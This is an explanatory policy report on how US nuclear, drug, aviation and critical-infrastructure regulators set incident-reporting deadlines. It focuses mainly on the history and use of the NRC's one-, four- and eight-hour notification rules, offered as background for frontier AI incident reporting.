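# Reporting deadlines in nuclear, aviation, drug and critical-infrastructure regulation as models for frontier AI

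## What is a reporting deadline in safety regulation meant to do?

A reporting deadline is a legal time limit for telling a regulator that something dangerous has happened. American law sets these limits for nuclear power plants, drug companies and airlines, and will soon set them for companies that run critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The limits range from "immediately" to two months, and a single event can fall under more than one of them. People working on AI policy have turned to these systems because a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) is usually the first to learn that one of its models has done something dangerous, and may be the only one to know. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have begun to set deadlines for these developers, but they have little record of AI incidents to draw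 on, while the older industries have decades of experience.

A single event can have two reporting deadlines. For example, at 7:04 p.m. on October 28, 2025, an automatic safety system at Unit 2 of the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania drove the control rods into the core and stopped the chain reaction. Engineers call this kind of emergency shutdown a scram. The plant telephoned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates nuclear power, at 10:57 p.m., which was three hours and 53 minutes later and within the four hours the law allowed.

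The caller had little information to give. According to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for October 28, 2025*, the plant was stable and the cause of the scram was under investigation. The control room had also received a report of a fire near the plant's switchyard. Fire engines had arrived with lights and sirens on, which alarmed people on social media, but the company had concluded that there was no fire. It did not yet know whether the fire report and the scram were related.

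Two days later, a company spokesperson said that a cloud of hydrogen had ignited while workers were filling a tank, and that this had triggered the shutdown, as The Keystone reported in *Talen Energy reports automatic shutdown at Luzerne County nuclear power plant* (2025). NRC inspectors later attributed the shutdown to a trip of the main generator, according to the NRC's *Susquehanna Steam Electric Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026). The two accounts may well describe successive steps in the same sequence of events, but the person who made the call had neither.

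The company also had to send the NRC a written report on the scram's causes and corrections within 60 days, by about December 27. Nobody could have written that report on the first evening, but the NRC still needed the call because the reactor was back at full power by November 4, more than seven weeks before the report was due.

### The parts of a reporting clock

A reporting clock is a legal time limit for making a report, counted from a defined starting point. A tiered clock sets shorter limits for more urgent kinds of event. Nuclear plants, for example, have limits of one, four and eight hours.

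The trigger is the fact that starts the clock. At Susquehanna, it was the activation of the reactor's protection system while the reactor was running. The time limit was four hours, but eCFR's *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires the call "as soon as practical", so an operator who can call after one hour is supposed to do so.

Nuclear plants report to the NRC's Operations Center, which has a dedicated telephone line to every control room. If that line fails, the plant must use an ordinary telephone or any other method that works. Naming one office and one line in the law helps because people handling an emergency should not have to work out whom to call.

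The first call is an initial notification, a short report that the company makes before it knows the causes. The regulation requires the caller to identify the category of event and little else. The NRC officer who answers tries to get the other details by asking questions.

A follow-up report corrects or explains the first one, and nuclear operators must make two kinds. During the event, they must call again at once if the plant's condition worsens, and they must report anything about its behavior that they do not understand. A written report comes later. eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* requires it to include a narrative that an engineer unfamiliar with the plant could follow, an assessment of the safety consequences, the planned corrections, and any similar earlier events at the same plant. Even this later report has to give the cause of each failure only "if known".

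The last part is retraction, in which the company withdraws a report after finding that it did not have to report the event. Late on July 28, 2025, both air conditioning systems for the control room of the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi were out of service for about half an hour. Operators called the NRC about three hours later, within the eight-hour limit for conditions that could have disabled a safety function. The company retracted the report about 37 hours after that call, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 31, 2025*. Engineers had traced the problem to a valve that had failed in its safe position, and one of the two systems would still have had cooling water in an accident.

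The NRC does not treat this as misbehavior. Its training text on the subject, a chapter of the *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, describes a general practice of reporting when in doubt and mentions no time limit for retractions.

### What starts the clock

Regulators commonly choose among four triggers:

- Occurrence: the clock starts when the event happens, as it did at Susquehanna at 7:04 p.m.
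- Discovery: it starts when the company finds the problem, as when an engineer notices that a safety pump has been out of order for a month.
- Receipt of information: it starts when word reaches the company, as when a doctor writes to a drug maker about a patient's liver failure.
- Reasonable belief: it starts when the company has good grounds to think that the event happened, as when a hospital's security staff conclude that intruders, and not a software fault, have locked its files.

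An event that sets off an alarm is discovered as it occurs, but a silent danger can go unnoticed for months. In one Georgia case, which the NRC published alongside the Grand Gulf retraction, two small radioactive sources lay at a car repossession lot from October 2024 until March 27, 2025. Those five months are detection lag, the time between the start of a dangerous condition and its discovery. A deadline of a few hours that ran strictly from occurrence would have passed long before anyone could have made a report. The NRC's regulation on telephone reports counts from "occurrence", but under the NRC's manual the clock starts at discovery for events that are no longer going on.

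A deadline that starts on receipt of information requires the least certainty, because a letter can start the clock before anyone at the company has checked it. If the deadline starts at reasonable belief instead, the company has time for an initial check, but people can later dispute when the belief became reasonable.

The event that starts the clock can matter more than the length of the deadline. At the Cook plant in Michigan, a test on April 22, 2025 found a fault in a part that helps control the voltage of an emergency diesel generator. A failure analysis identified the cause on June 6. The plant's operator telephoned the NRC on July 29, 98 days after the test, and promised a written notice within another 30 days. The rules on defective parts let a company evaluate a problem before the duty to notify begins, so the regulator can wait months for a notice even though the company has only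 days to send it once that duty begins.

The table lists the main reporting deadlines in the four American systems. The drug deadline comes from section 314.80 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the aviation deadlines come from part 830 of title 49 and section 121.703 of title 14.

| System | Trigger | Time limit | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Declaration of an emergency | 1 hour | NRC |
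| | Occurrence of another listed event (discovery, if it is already over) | 1, 4 or 8 hours, by type of event | NRC |
| | Discovery of an event that requires a written report | 60 days | NRC |
| Medicines | Receipt of information about a serious and unexpected side effect | 15 calendar days | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Aviation | Occurrence of an accident or listed serious incident | Immediately; written report on an accident within 10 days | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) |
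| | Occurrence of a listed mechanical failure at an airline | 96 hours after the close of the reporting day | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| Critical infrastructure (cyber) | Reasonable belief that a serious cyber incident occurred | 72 hours | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| | Payment of a ransom | 24 hours | CISA |

The deadlines for reporting cyber incidents come from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which covers a broad range of owners and operators in 16 sectors, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). These deadlines are not yet binding. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final rule was still under White House review on November 10, 2026. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies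 have to report incidents to CISA.

### What regulators want the reports for

The recipient's intended use of a report explains why some deadlines are one hour and others are 60 days.

A regulator needs reports fastest when it may have to respond to an emergency. If a reactor is in serious trouble, the NRC opens its incident response centers, alerts other federal agencies and checks the plant's advice to local authorities on protecting people nearby. These steps become less useful with each hour of delay. For the more serious classes of emergency, the plant must also switch on a data link within an hour so that the agency can see pressures, water levels and radiation readings directly. The NRC acknowledges that the vast majority of event reports never lead to such a response. The short deadline exists for the few that do, which may be hard to identify at first.

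A second use is to warn others who face the same danger, and the tolerable delay depends on how fast that danger spreads. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official whom Mascellino quotes, described the idea as "one organization's detection is another's protection." The agency hears from one victim, recognizes a campaign and alerts the likely next targets. Intruders can move on to another company within days or hours, so a warning that takes a month is of little use. The faulty part at Cook came from an outside supplier, and other plants that may have bought the same part would also want to know. But a manufacturing flaw doesn't spread from plant to plant, so a delay of some weeks is easier to defend.

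How quickly a regulator must be ready to answer public concern has little to do with how dangerous the event was. Nuclear operators have four hours to tell the NRC about a safety-related event for which they plan a news release or notify another government agency. Susquehanna's call was made partly under this rule, because the company had told Pennsylvania's emergency management agency about the fire engines. In such a case the NRC may have nothing to do except answer questions, but it can do that only if it hears about the event before journalists and neighbors do, or not long after.

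Learning from patterns can wait longest. NRC specialists read the written reports for weaknesses in design, operation or equipment, look for small events that could precede larger ones, and send notices to the rest of the industry. This work depends on comparing events. The Keystone reported NRC counts of 29 scrams at American plants in 2025 up to late October, and eight at Susquehanna's two reactors since 2020. Such counts become useful when each scram is recorded with its correct cause. Taking an extra week to find the cause does almost no harm to the analysis, while recording a wrong one puts the event into the wrong pattern.

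### Speed against accuracy

An early report contains fewer facts. When Unit 1 of the Hatch plant in Georgia shut down on April 23, 2026, the operators called the NRC three hours and 26 minutes later. They could explain that reactor pressure had risen because the turbine's control valves had closed slowly, over about a minute, but not why the valves had closed, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 24, 2026*. Dave Lochbaum, a nuclear safety specialist who once worked as a consultant at Susquehanna, told The Keystone that it is not unusual for the cause of a scram, or rapid shutdown, to be unknown right after the event.

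Early reports also bring more false alarms. Had the Grand Gulf operators had two days to report, they would have found the valve first and probably never called. An agency that staffs a telephone line around the clock can easily handle one needless call, but the burden grows with the number of companies and events that a rule covers. During the CIRCIA rulemaking, commenters worried that CISA's proposed definition of an incident would flood the agency with low-impact reports, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. They objected to the breadth of the definition, not the 72-hour deadline, but the two are connected because a company with less time to sort serious incidents from trivial ones will report more of the trivial ones.

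Reporting also burdens the company, because the people who know enough to make a useful call are often the ones dealing with the emergency. The NRC wants callers who understand the event, but it also holds that the operator's first responsibility is to stabilize the plant.

However, a report may arrive too late to act on. The 60-day report would have come far too late to help decide whether Susquehanna could safely restart. The NRC did not need it for that decision because it has inspectors assigned to the plant, who, as Lochbaum pointed out, can verify that a reactor is safe to restart before the written report exists. An agency with no staff on site would need more information from the early reports.

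Splitting the duty to report into a quick call and a slower written report removes much of the conflict, which is the best reason for giving one event two deadlines. But somebody still has to decide how sure the company must be before it calls.

### Late reports and missing reports

A company can miss a reporting deadline by sending the report late or by never sending it. A late report leaves evidence. Each NRC entry gives the times of the event and the call, so anyone can calculate how long the company took to report.

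Even counting the days between an event and its report may not show whether the report was late, because the deadline may not start with the event. On July 30, 2025, the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama made what it described as a 60-day notification about a false safety signal on May 30, 61 days earlier. However, the limit runs from discovery, and the NRC entry doesn't give a discovery date, so the notification may have been on time.

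A report that is never filed does not appear in any count of late reports, and the regulator learns that it is missing only if someone discovers the event another way. In 2020, NRC inspectors found that the operator of the Susquehanna nuclear plant had raised a reactor above 26 percent power with two channels of its protection system out of order. The plant's operating rules prohibited this, and the operator had not submitted the required written report. It then filed one, dated December 21, 2020.

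Punctuality figures tend to make an industry look better than it is, because they cover only the reports that the regulator receives. Suppose that companies owe 100 reports in a year and send 80, 76 of them on time. The regulator sees that 95 percent of the reports it received met the deadline. Only 76 percent of the owed reports arrived on time, but the regulator cannot calculate that figure because it does not know about the other 20 events. If the deadline is counted from the discovery of a problem, a company that monitors its equipment badly will discover fewer problems and owe fewer reports, and it can still have a perfect punctuality record.

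## Why must some nuclear plant events be reported in one hour and others in four or eight?

The NRC sets the time limit for a telephone report according to how soon it might have to act on the event. If a plant declares an emergency, the agency may have to respond at once, so the plant has one hour to call. After a scram like the one at Susquehanna, the agency may want to follow the event as it unfolds, so the limit is four hours. If operators find a fault that could have disabled a safety system, the agency may want to start a special inspection within about a day, so the limit is eight hours.

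The NRC took 20 years to arrive at this scheme. In 1980 it gave plants one hour for every event on its list. In 1983 it added a four-hour limit, mostly to take pressure off the operators. In 2000 it added the eight-hour limit and matched each limit to an action the agency might take.

### What the regulation requires

Section 50.72 of the NRC's regulations covers the telephone reports. Plants sort emergencies into four classes, from an "unusual event" up to a "general emergency". A plant that declares any of the four must notify state and local authorities first and the NRC immediately afterwards, no later than one hour after the declaration, according to eCFR. The hour starts at the declaration, so it does not include the time operators spend working out whether they have an emergency.

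Only one other event has a one-hour limit. Every reactor has technical specifications, a set of operating rules that form part of its license and state, for example, which pumps must work while the reactor runs. Operators may break these rules in an emergency if they must act immediately to protect the public and no permitted action would be enough. They then have an hour to tell the NRC. The regulation lists this under "non-emergency events", which means only that the plant has not formally declared an emergency.

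Four kinds of event have a four-hour limit. Two of them applied at Susquehanna: a scram of a running reactor, and a safety-related event that the company plans to announce or has reported to another agency. The third is a shutdown that the technical specifications require. Suppose the specifications allow a reactor to run for three days with an emergency pump out of order, and the repair takes longer. The four hours start when the operators begin to shut the reactor down, not when the pump broke.

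The fourth concerns the emergency core cooling system, which pours water into a reactor that has lost its normal coolant. A plant must report when this system injects water in response to real conditions in the reactor, or when it should have done so but did not. The NRC's *Immediate Notification Requirements of Significant Events At Operating Nuclear Power Reactors* (1983), which set out an earlier version of this requirement, gives the example of operators disabling all the pumps when conditions call for them, which is reportable even though no water flows.

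Most events on the eight-hour list are conditions that someone finds or safety equipment starting up. The Grand Gulf air conditioning fault fell under this list as a condition that could have prevented a safety system from doing its job. A single broken part does not count if a working backup was available, but it may count if the backup could fail in the same way. In the NRC's 1983 example, a pump fails because of improper lubrication and the backup pump has the same defect.

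Plants also have eight hours to report an "unanalyzed condition", a state that the plant's safety studies did not cover, if it significantly degrades safety. For example, a plant must report gas pockets in a cooling pipe if they could keep the system from carrying heat away from the core, but not if they are small and an analysis has shown them to be harmless.

The plant's duty to report continues after the first call. While the event lasts, the plant must tell the NRC at once if it moves from one emergency class to another or ends the emergency. It must also report the results of its assessments and whether its protective measures are working. If the NRC asks, the plant must keep a line open continuously, so the call can last for hours.

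Some events require a telephone call, some require a written report under section 50.73, and some require both. The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* presents the two sets of requirements side by side. A plant must call when it begins a required shutdown, but it must submit a written report only if it completes the shutdown. If operators repair the pump halfway through and return to full power, they only have to make the call. Running a reactor in a way that the technical specifications prohibit requires a written report but no call. The report that Susquehanna's operator had failed to submit in 2020 concerned this kind of violation.

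### One hour for everything

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Eleven months later, on February 29, 1980, the NRC ordered plants to report twelve types of significant event within one hour. It put the rule into effect immediately, without first publishing a draft for comment. The agency wanted to hear about events in which it might have to act at once to protect the public or needed accurate information to answer public concern.

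The same year, Congress also told the NRC to add a reporting condition to the license of every commercial power reactor. The company had to notify the agency immediately of any accident that could release more radioactive material than normal operation allows, and it could lose its license if it failed to do so.

By 1983, the NRC had received more than three years of calls, many of them useless to it. Plants had to call when a worker with chest pains went to the hospital, even if the illness had nothing to do with radiation. They also had to call when a security computer failed for a few minutes, or when the reading on a ventilation stack monitor rose by a few percent, although the radiation was still 100,000 times below the permitted level. The NRC removed all three requirements from the rule, but it had to amend a separate security regulation to eliminate all such security reports.

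The NRC wrote that there had been "many occasions" when plant staff could not say whether they were reporting under section 50.72, under their technical specifications or as a courtesy. The duty officer then had trouble judging how serious the company thought the event was, so callers must now identify the category of event. A few companies objected that this was a burden, but the NRC replied that plant staff ought to know which requirement they were meeting.

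One proposed requirement might have made plants less safe. The NRC wanted a report of any accidental release of radioactivity that led to the evacuation of a building. In ten of the 20 letters it received on the 1983 rule, commenters called this unclear and counterproductive, because a manager might hesitate to order an evacuation knowing it would require a call to the regulator. Several added that small spills and disturbed dust often empty a room for a while. The NRC agreed and limited the requirement to events that significantly hamper the staff in running the plant safely. Fifteen of the 20 letters came from utilities, which had an obvious interest in fewer reports, but the objection is sound, because a company can avoid a report by avoiding the action that triggers it, which in this case was a precaution.

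### Four hours, so that the same shift makes the call

Two of the letters asked for a new category, with a limit of four to six hours, for events that did not warrant a call within one hour. The NRC chose four hours. It said the extra time would reduce the burden on the people responsible for keeping the plant safe, but a much longer limit would make it harder to reach people who had been on shift during the event while their memories were fresh.

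The NRC did not calculate the four-hour limit, and the second reason supports it only in part. If a shift lasts eight hours and events are spread evenly over it, half of them happen with less than four hours left. A plant that took the full four hours to report one of these events would call after the shift had changed. With 12-hour shifts, that would be true of a third of events. The NRC seems to have known this, since it wrote that four hours would make a call from those involved "more likely". A six-hour limit would have made such a call less likely, and a two-hour limit would have made it more likely but caused more interruption.

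The NRC kept the one-hour limit for declared emergencies and for events that could grow into one. It argued that it could not carry out its own duties in the most serious events if it learned of them later. It said it did not set a shorter limit because it did not want to interfere with the operators' handling of an accident "in the first few critical minutes".

The NRC extended the deadline for reporting scrams from one hour to four. It agreed that scrams mattered less to immediate safety than some other events, but it rejected the claim in some of the letters that they were "non-events", because reports of scrams had helped it identify safety problems.

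The 1983 rule also introduced the four-hour report of events that a company plans to announce. The NRC was raising the thresholds for reporting injuries and small releases of radioactivity, and it expected a few events below the new thresholds to still attract press coverage. The new requirement let the NRC learn of those few without requiring reports of all the others.

### How North Carolina helped to keep the four-hour limit

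The 1983 rule lasted, with minor changes, until the NRC proposed a simpler one in July 1999. Plants would still have one hour to report emergencies and emergency departures from their technical specifications. They would have eight hours to report all other events that required a call, and 60 days instead of 30 for written reports. Most utilities that commented liked having only three time limits.

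The only state agency to comment, North Carolina's Division of Radiation Protection, objected. It wanted to keep the four-hour limit for releases of radioactivity into air or water above set concentrations, the transport of a contaminated person to a hospital, and events that involved a news release or a notice to another agency. The division advises state officials independently during an emergency, and it argued that late information could delay decisions about public health. The state could ask the plant directly, but it had found that hard during an incident unless federal rules required prompt reporting. Illinois had made similar comments at an earlier stage.

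The NRC's final rule, published in October 2000, kept the four-hour limit but granted only part of North Carolina's request. Plants still had four hours to report events that involved a news release or a notice to another agency, but they now had eight hours to report the transport of a contaminated person. The NRC dropped the separate telephone-reporting requirement for the two kinds of radioactive release because it reasoned that a plant would declare an emergency over any release large enough to need a prompt call.

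The agency also put scrams, required shutdowns and the injection of emergency cooling water on the four-hour list, though North Carolina had not mentioned them, so the state's letter was not the only cause of the change. *Rulemaking to Modify the Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors* (Travers, 2000), in which the NRC's senior manager asked the commissioners to approve the rule, attributed the change both to the comments and to a fresh look at what information the agency needed.

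That review produced the clearest reasons the NRC has given for its time limits. Plants have four hours to report events that may require the agency to answer public concern or take "reasonably prompt action", such as partly activating its response plan to monitor what happens next. They have eight hours to report events that may require it to act within about a day, for example by starting a special inspection. If a plant takes all eight hours, the NRC still has about 16 hours to decide whether to act.

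The four-hour deadline is less suited to following an event as it unfolds. A scram takes seconds, and the reactor at Susquehanna was already stable when the plant called. An agency that wants to monitor such an event would do better with a call in the first hour, which the 1983 rule required for two of the three plant events on the four-hour list. The duty to call "as soon as practical" reduces the problem, but it is much harder to enforce than a fixed time limit.

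The table shows how the limits changed. It leaves out the events that the NRC took off the telephone list in 2000.

| Event | Limit under the 1983 rules | Limit since the 2000 rule took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Emergency departure from technical specifications | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Start of a required shutdown | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Injection of emergency cooling water | 1 hour | 4 hours |
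| Scram of a running reactor | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| News release or notice to another agency | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Serious degradation of a running plant | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Major loss of emergency communications or assessment | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Condition that could have disabled a safety function | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Contaminated person taken to an outside hospital | 4 hours | 8 hours |
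| Written report | 30 days | 60 days |

Every reporting deadline that the NRC changed became longer. The agency started with the shortest deadline it thought operators could manage, then extended some deadlines as it learned which calls it acted on.

Utilities gave the detailed argument for doubling the deadline for written reports to 60 days. They said the extra time would let engineers finish their evaluations before writing, which would make the reports more complete and reduce the number of revisions and supplements. The NRC gave a more general reason, that it was extending deadlines to match when it needed the information. The change did little to delay news of urgent events, because the agency hears about most of them by telephone within hours.

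### What the NRC stopped asking for in 2000

In 2000 the NRC stopped requiring prompt calls for several more kinds of event. One was the false start of a safety system, for instance when a technician dropped an electrical lead during a test. A false start is little evidence of danger at the plant, so the NRC did not need to hear of it promptly. But it does show whether the equipment works when triggered unexpectedly, and the NRC used this information to estimate reliability. It therefore still required a report within 60 days, which the plant could make by telephone instead of in writing.

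The NRC also stopped requiring reports of old problems. Engineers sometimes discover that a safety system was out of order years earlier and has since been repaired. The utilities wanted to stop reporting such cases after two years, which covers one refueling cycle. The NRC chose three years to match the period over which it tracked each plant's performance.

A third change made plants report the same safety systems. Plants had to report whenever an "engineered safety feature" started up, but which systems had that label depended on each plant's own safety documents. Several plants did not apply it to their emergency diesel generators, which are among the most important safety equipment on the site, while most plants applied it to minor systems such as the ventilation of the fuel building. The NRC replaced the label with a single list of systems for all plants. Most of the utilities that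 commented opposed the list, but the NRC expected it to reduce the total number of reports, because dropping the minor systems would eliminate more reports than adding major ones at some plants would create.

The NRC did not accept every request to report less. It refused to let utilities stop reporting failures of a high-pressure cooling system when other systems could have done the same job, partly because it counted such failures when it assessed a plant's performance. A separate letter asked it to add "or discovery" next to "occurrence" in the eight-hour rule. The NRC thought this unnecessary because its guidelines already covered problems that plants discover late.

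Travers expected no meaningful savings for the NRC from receiving fewer reports. The benefit would go to the plants.

### The same limits for cyberattacks

The NRC has a separate regulation for cyberattacks on nuclear plants, section 73.77, which uses the same three deadlines but sorts attacks by how far they have progressed. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, as of January 2025, a plant has one hour to report an attack that harmed its safety, security or emergency functions, and four hours if the attack could have caused such harm. It has eight hours to report signs that someone may be gathering information or planning an attack, such as a stranger asking a contractor about the plant's network.

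The plant must also call within four hours if it suspects an attack by anyone with physical or electronic access to the protected computers. This applies even if it has found no damage, because an insider who hasn't acted yet may still be able to do serious harm.

The one-hour limit and most of the four-hour limits start when the plant discovers the event, while the eight-hour limit starts when it receives the information. The plant must log weaknesses in its defenses in its internal records within 24 hours, but it does not have to report them by phone.

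A cyber report may contain classified information, which a caller should not give over an ordinary telephone. If the plant's secure line is down, the plant must still call the NRC on time, report as much as it can without revealing classified information, and say that the secure line is unavailable. If the event is serious enough, the NRC's emergency managers can then tell the caller to give the classified details over the open line.

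The plant must send a written report within 60 days of the call, except for signs of planning and for events that required a call only because the plant had told another agency. A plant can retract a call by telephone if it gives its reasons, but it must also revise the written report if it has already sent one.

### A shorter list for new kinds of reactor

In April 2026, new NRC regulations took effect for companies that want to build reactors of new designs, including ones not cooled by ordinary water. The limits are still one, four and eight hours, but the list of events is shorter, as eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants* shows. The four-hour limit applies to three kinds of event instead of four, and the eight-hour limit applies to two kinds instead of five.

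Some of the differences follow from the technology. The list omits emergency core cooling systems, which some new designs will not have in the usual form. It adds any unplanned movement, change of state or chemical reaction of a significant amount of radioactive material. In a reactor whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt, this would presumably include fuel freezing in a pipe.

The new rules also omit some requirements for reasons unrelated to the design. Plants under these rules do not have to call when they send a contaminated person to a hospital or are about to issue a news release. The news release requirement was the only part of North Carolina's request that the NRC granted in full in 2000. Plants may also send their four- and eight-hour reports by means other than the emergency telephone line if they confirm that the NRC has received them.

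Existing plants may soon have a different list as well. The industry has petitioned the NRC to abolish the non-emergency reports, and *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the agency proposed updating the requirements for them in September 2026. The proposal is part of a broad revision of reactor regulation under an executive order. A February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (NRC, 2026), had listed the proposal for May and the final rule for November 23. In June, the NRC (2026) also proposed rewriting its security regulations, so the time limits for reporting cyberattacks could change too.

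## Do the nuclear reports arrive on time, and does the regulator use them?

The NRC uses the reports, usually within a day or so, but it can point to few cases in which it acted within hours. It is harder to tell how many reports arrive late, because the agency's figures count late and on-time reports together. Much of the evidence comes from a dispute that began in 2018, when the nuclear industry asked the NRC to abolish every telephone report except those about declared emergencies. The agency had to explain in its response what it did with the calls. It refused in 2021 to abolish all of them, but in 2024 its staff proposed dropping six of the 11 categories.

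### From the call to an inspection

Trained officers take the calls 24 hours a day at the NRC's Headquarters Operations Center in Rockville, Maryland. They take reports about radioactive materials as well as reactors, and the center records every call to ensure the details are accurate.

The officer enters the event in a database, and staff receive it in a regular morning email. If the event looks serious, such as a scram with complications, the officer phones the people concerned as soon as the entry is complete. Staff and managers typically hear of such an event within an hour of the plant's call, according to the NRC's 2021 reply to the industry, *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events*. A plant has four hours to report a scram, so a manager may not hear of one until about five hours after it happened.

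The center typically posts the report on the NRC's public website by the next business day, according to the agency's *Proposed Rule* (Furstenau, 2024).

The NRC then has to decide whether to send a team. Regional staff and the plant's resident inspectors (NRC employees stationed at the site) can compare the event with a set of criteria as soon as the report comes in. They may leave it to routine inspection, send a special inspection team, or send an "augmented" team to investigate in more detail. The NRC calls these team visits reactive inspections.

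### How many reports the plants make

From 2017 to 2022, operators made about 2.3 non-emergency reports per reactor each year, according to the NRC staff's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, prepared for the 2024 proposal. For a fleet of about 95 reactors, that is a little over 200 reports a year, or about four a week.

The staff also calculated averages for each category from data going back to 2000. These add up to 3.6 reports per reactor per year, including reports that plants later retracted, although an event that meets two criteria may count twice.

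| Event | Time limit | Reports per reactor per year | 2024 staff proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency departure from technical specifications | 1 hour | 0.005 | Keep |
| Start of a required shutdown | 4 hours | 0.171 | Keep |
| Scram of a running reactor | 4 hours | 0.466 | Keep |
| Injection of emergency cooling water | 4 hours | 0.045 | Drop |
| News release or notice to another agency | 4 hours | 0.527 | Drop |
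| Serious degradation of the plant | 8 hours | 0.138 | Keep, with clearer guidance |
| Unanalyzed condition | 8 hours | 0.262 | Keep, with clearer guidance |
| Safety system starting up in response to real conditions | 8 hours | 0.478 | Drop |
| Condition that could have disabled a safety function | 8 hours | 0.743 | Drop |
| Contaminated person taken to an outside hospital | 8 hours | 0.032 | Drop |
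| Major loss of emergency communications, response or assessment | 8 hours | 0.778 | Drop |

Some of these events are very rare. At the average rate, a single reactor would report an emergency departure from its technical specifications once every 200 years.

None of these numbers shows how many calls were late. The NRC staff assumed that every plant fully complied with the existing rules when they estimated costs, following the agency's guidance for such estimates. The NRC's 2021 reply to the industry also gave no figure for late calls. The posted reports don't provide enough information to calculate a reliable rate, because some, like the one from Browns Ferry, give no discovery date.

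Susquehanna, Hatch and Grand Gulf all called on time. Susquehanna had seven minutes left and Hatch had 34, which suggests that some operators use most of the four hours they are allowed. But three calls are too few to represent several thousand, and plants do sometimes fail to report, as Susquehanna did with a written report in 2020.

According to the NRC, retractions have become less common in recent years in the categories that its staff proposed to drop. The staff expected the decline to continue as companies gained experience. The decline could reflect better screening or, more worryingly, a growing reluctance to call when in doubt.

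### The industry's case against the calls

Bill Pitesa filed the petition in August 2018 on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. He did not ask the NRC to change the one-hour reports of declared emergencies or the 60-day written reports. The NRC received 16 comments. The 11 that supported the petition all came from the institute and companies that run reactors. A private citizen and a nongovernmental organization opposed it.

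The institute's broadest argument was that the NRC already knew what companies reported in the calls. Companies have procedures for informing the resident inspectors, who can pass the news to their managers. The NRC replied that companies inform the inspectors voluntarily and may not do so quickly. If a reactor scrammed on a Friday night, the inspector might not hear about it until Monday morning.

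Doane (2020), then the NRC's senior manager, had argued in *Petition for Rulemaking and Rulemaking Plan on Immediate Notification Requirements* that the NRC cannot enforce a voluntary practice, and that a company can change or abandon one without telling the NRC. Doane also thought that inspectors who had to collect and relay information would have less time to oversee the plant's response, and that by giving them that job the NRC would be admitting it still needed the reports.

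The institute also argued that the calls distract people responding to the event. The NRC accepted part of this. A company knows when it is issuing a news release, so reporting one takes little more than a phone call. Reporting an unanalyzed condition may take much more work, because engineers have to decide whether the rule applies. Some commenters asked whether a plant without enough staff to decide if an event is reportable has enough to respond to it. This question is a little unfair, since the same few experts may be needed for both jobs in the first hours.

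Three of the categories require a call but no written report, and the institute said that none concerned reactor safety. It called the reports of news releases and contaminated patients "courtesy calls". The NRC agreed that these events do not directly affect the reactor, but said that it wanted to be ready for public concern and that a contaminated patient might carry radioactive material off the site. The NRC defended the third category, the loss of emergency capabilities, more firmly, because if a plant can no longer assess an accident properly, the agency may need to check immediately that a substitute would let the emergency plan work.

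The institute thought the written reports were enough to inform the public. The NRC agreed, except for events that cause immediate concern. Two private citizens suggested, as a compromise, that plants make fewer calls but submit written reports within 30 days. The NRC answered that companies might then explain less about root causes, and that the reports would still arrive much later than the existing calls.

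The companies said they learned little from one another's calls, which contain too little detail to act on. They relied instead on the written reports, NRC inspection reports and bulletins, and a database that the industry runs through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. So the calls seem to do little to warn other plants directly. The nongovernmental organization gave a better reason for keeping them, which is that some conditions may be more serious than they first appear.

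### Has the NRC ever acted within hours?

The institute argued in its petition that a four-hour limit makes sense only if the NRC might have to act before an eight-hour shift ends, and an eight-hour limit only if it might have to act soon after the next shift begins. It said that in almost 40 years the NRC had never acted that quickly to protect the public after a non-emergency call, a claim the agency could check against its own records. It added that the NRC sent inspection teams for only 1 percent of these events.

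The NRC disagreed and reported that it had carried out 140 reactive inspections from 2006 to 2018, or about 11 a year. It averaged about 14 a year through 2012 and about seven a year after that, with four in 2018.

This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the NRC described the calls only as a "potential trigger" for an inspection and did not say how many of the 140 inspections began with one. Even an inspection that starts the next day doesn't show that the plant needed to call within four or eight hours, since a call within 12 might have been early enough.

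The agency also described two events from 2015. In April, both reactors at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland shut down automatically. The NRC evaluated the event and decided within about 24 hours to send a special inspection team. Local news media covered the shutdown, so the agency could also use early information to answer questions.

The other event was at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, where a winter storm in January cut off outside power and the reactor scrammed. About ten hours later, the plant reported again because equipment had failed and the response had become complicated. The NRC's incident response center then began monitoring the event, although conditions at the plant did not meet the criteria for activating its emergency plan.

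The Pilgrim case comes closest to refuting the institute's claim, because the NRC responded to a non-emergency call while the event was still going on. But the NRC was responding to the later report of complications, so the case supports the duty to keep reporting at least as much as the four-hour limit on the first call. Neither case shows the NRC intervening to protect the public within a single shift, so neither refutes the institute's claim if it is read that narrowly.

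But that test is demanding because the four-hour limit is also meant to let the agency follow an event, as it did at Pilgrim.

### What vague wording costs

The industry's objections to the wording of the rule were more persuasive. Plants must report a condition if it leaves the plant "seriously" degraded, if it "significantly" degrades safety, or if it "could" have disabled a safety function. One commenter told the NRC that these words lead to strenuous debates inside companies and with the agency. Another complained that training staff to make such infrequent reports takes time away from other training.

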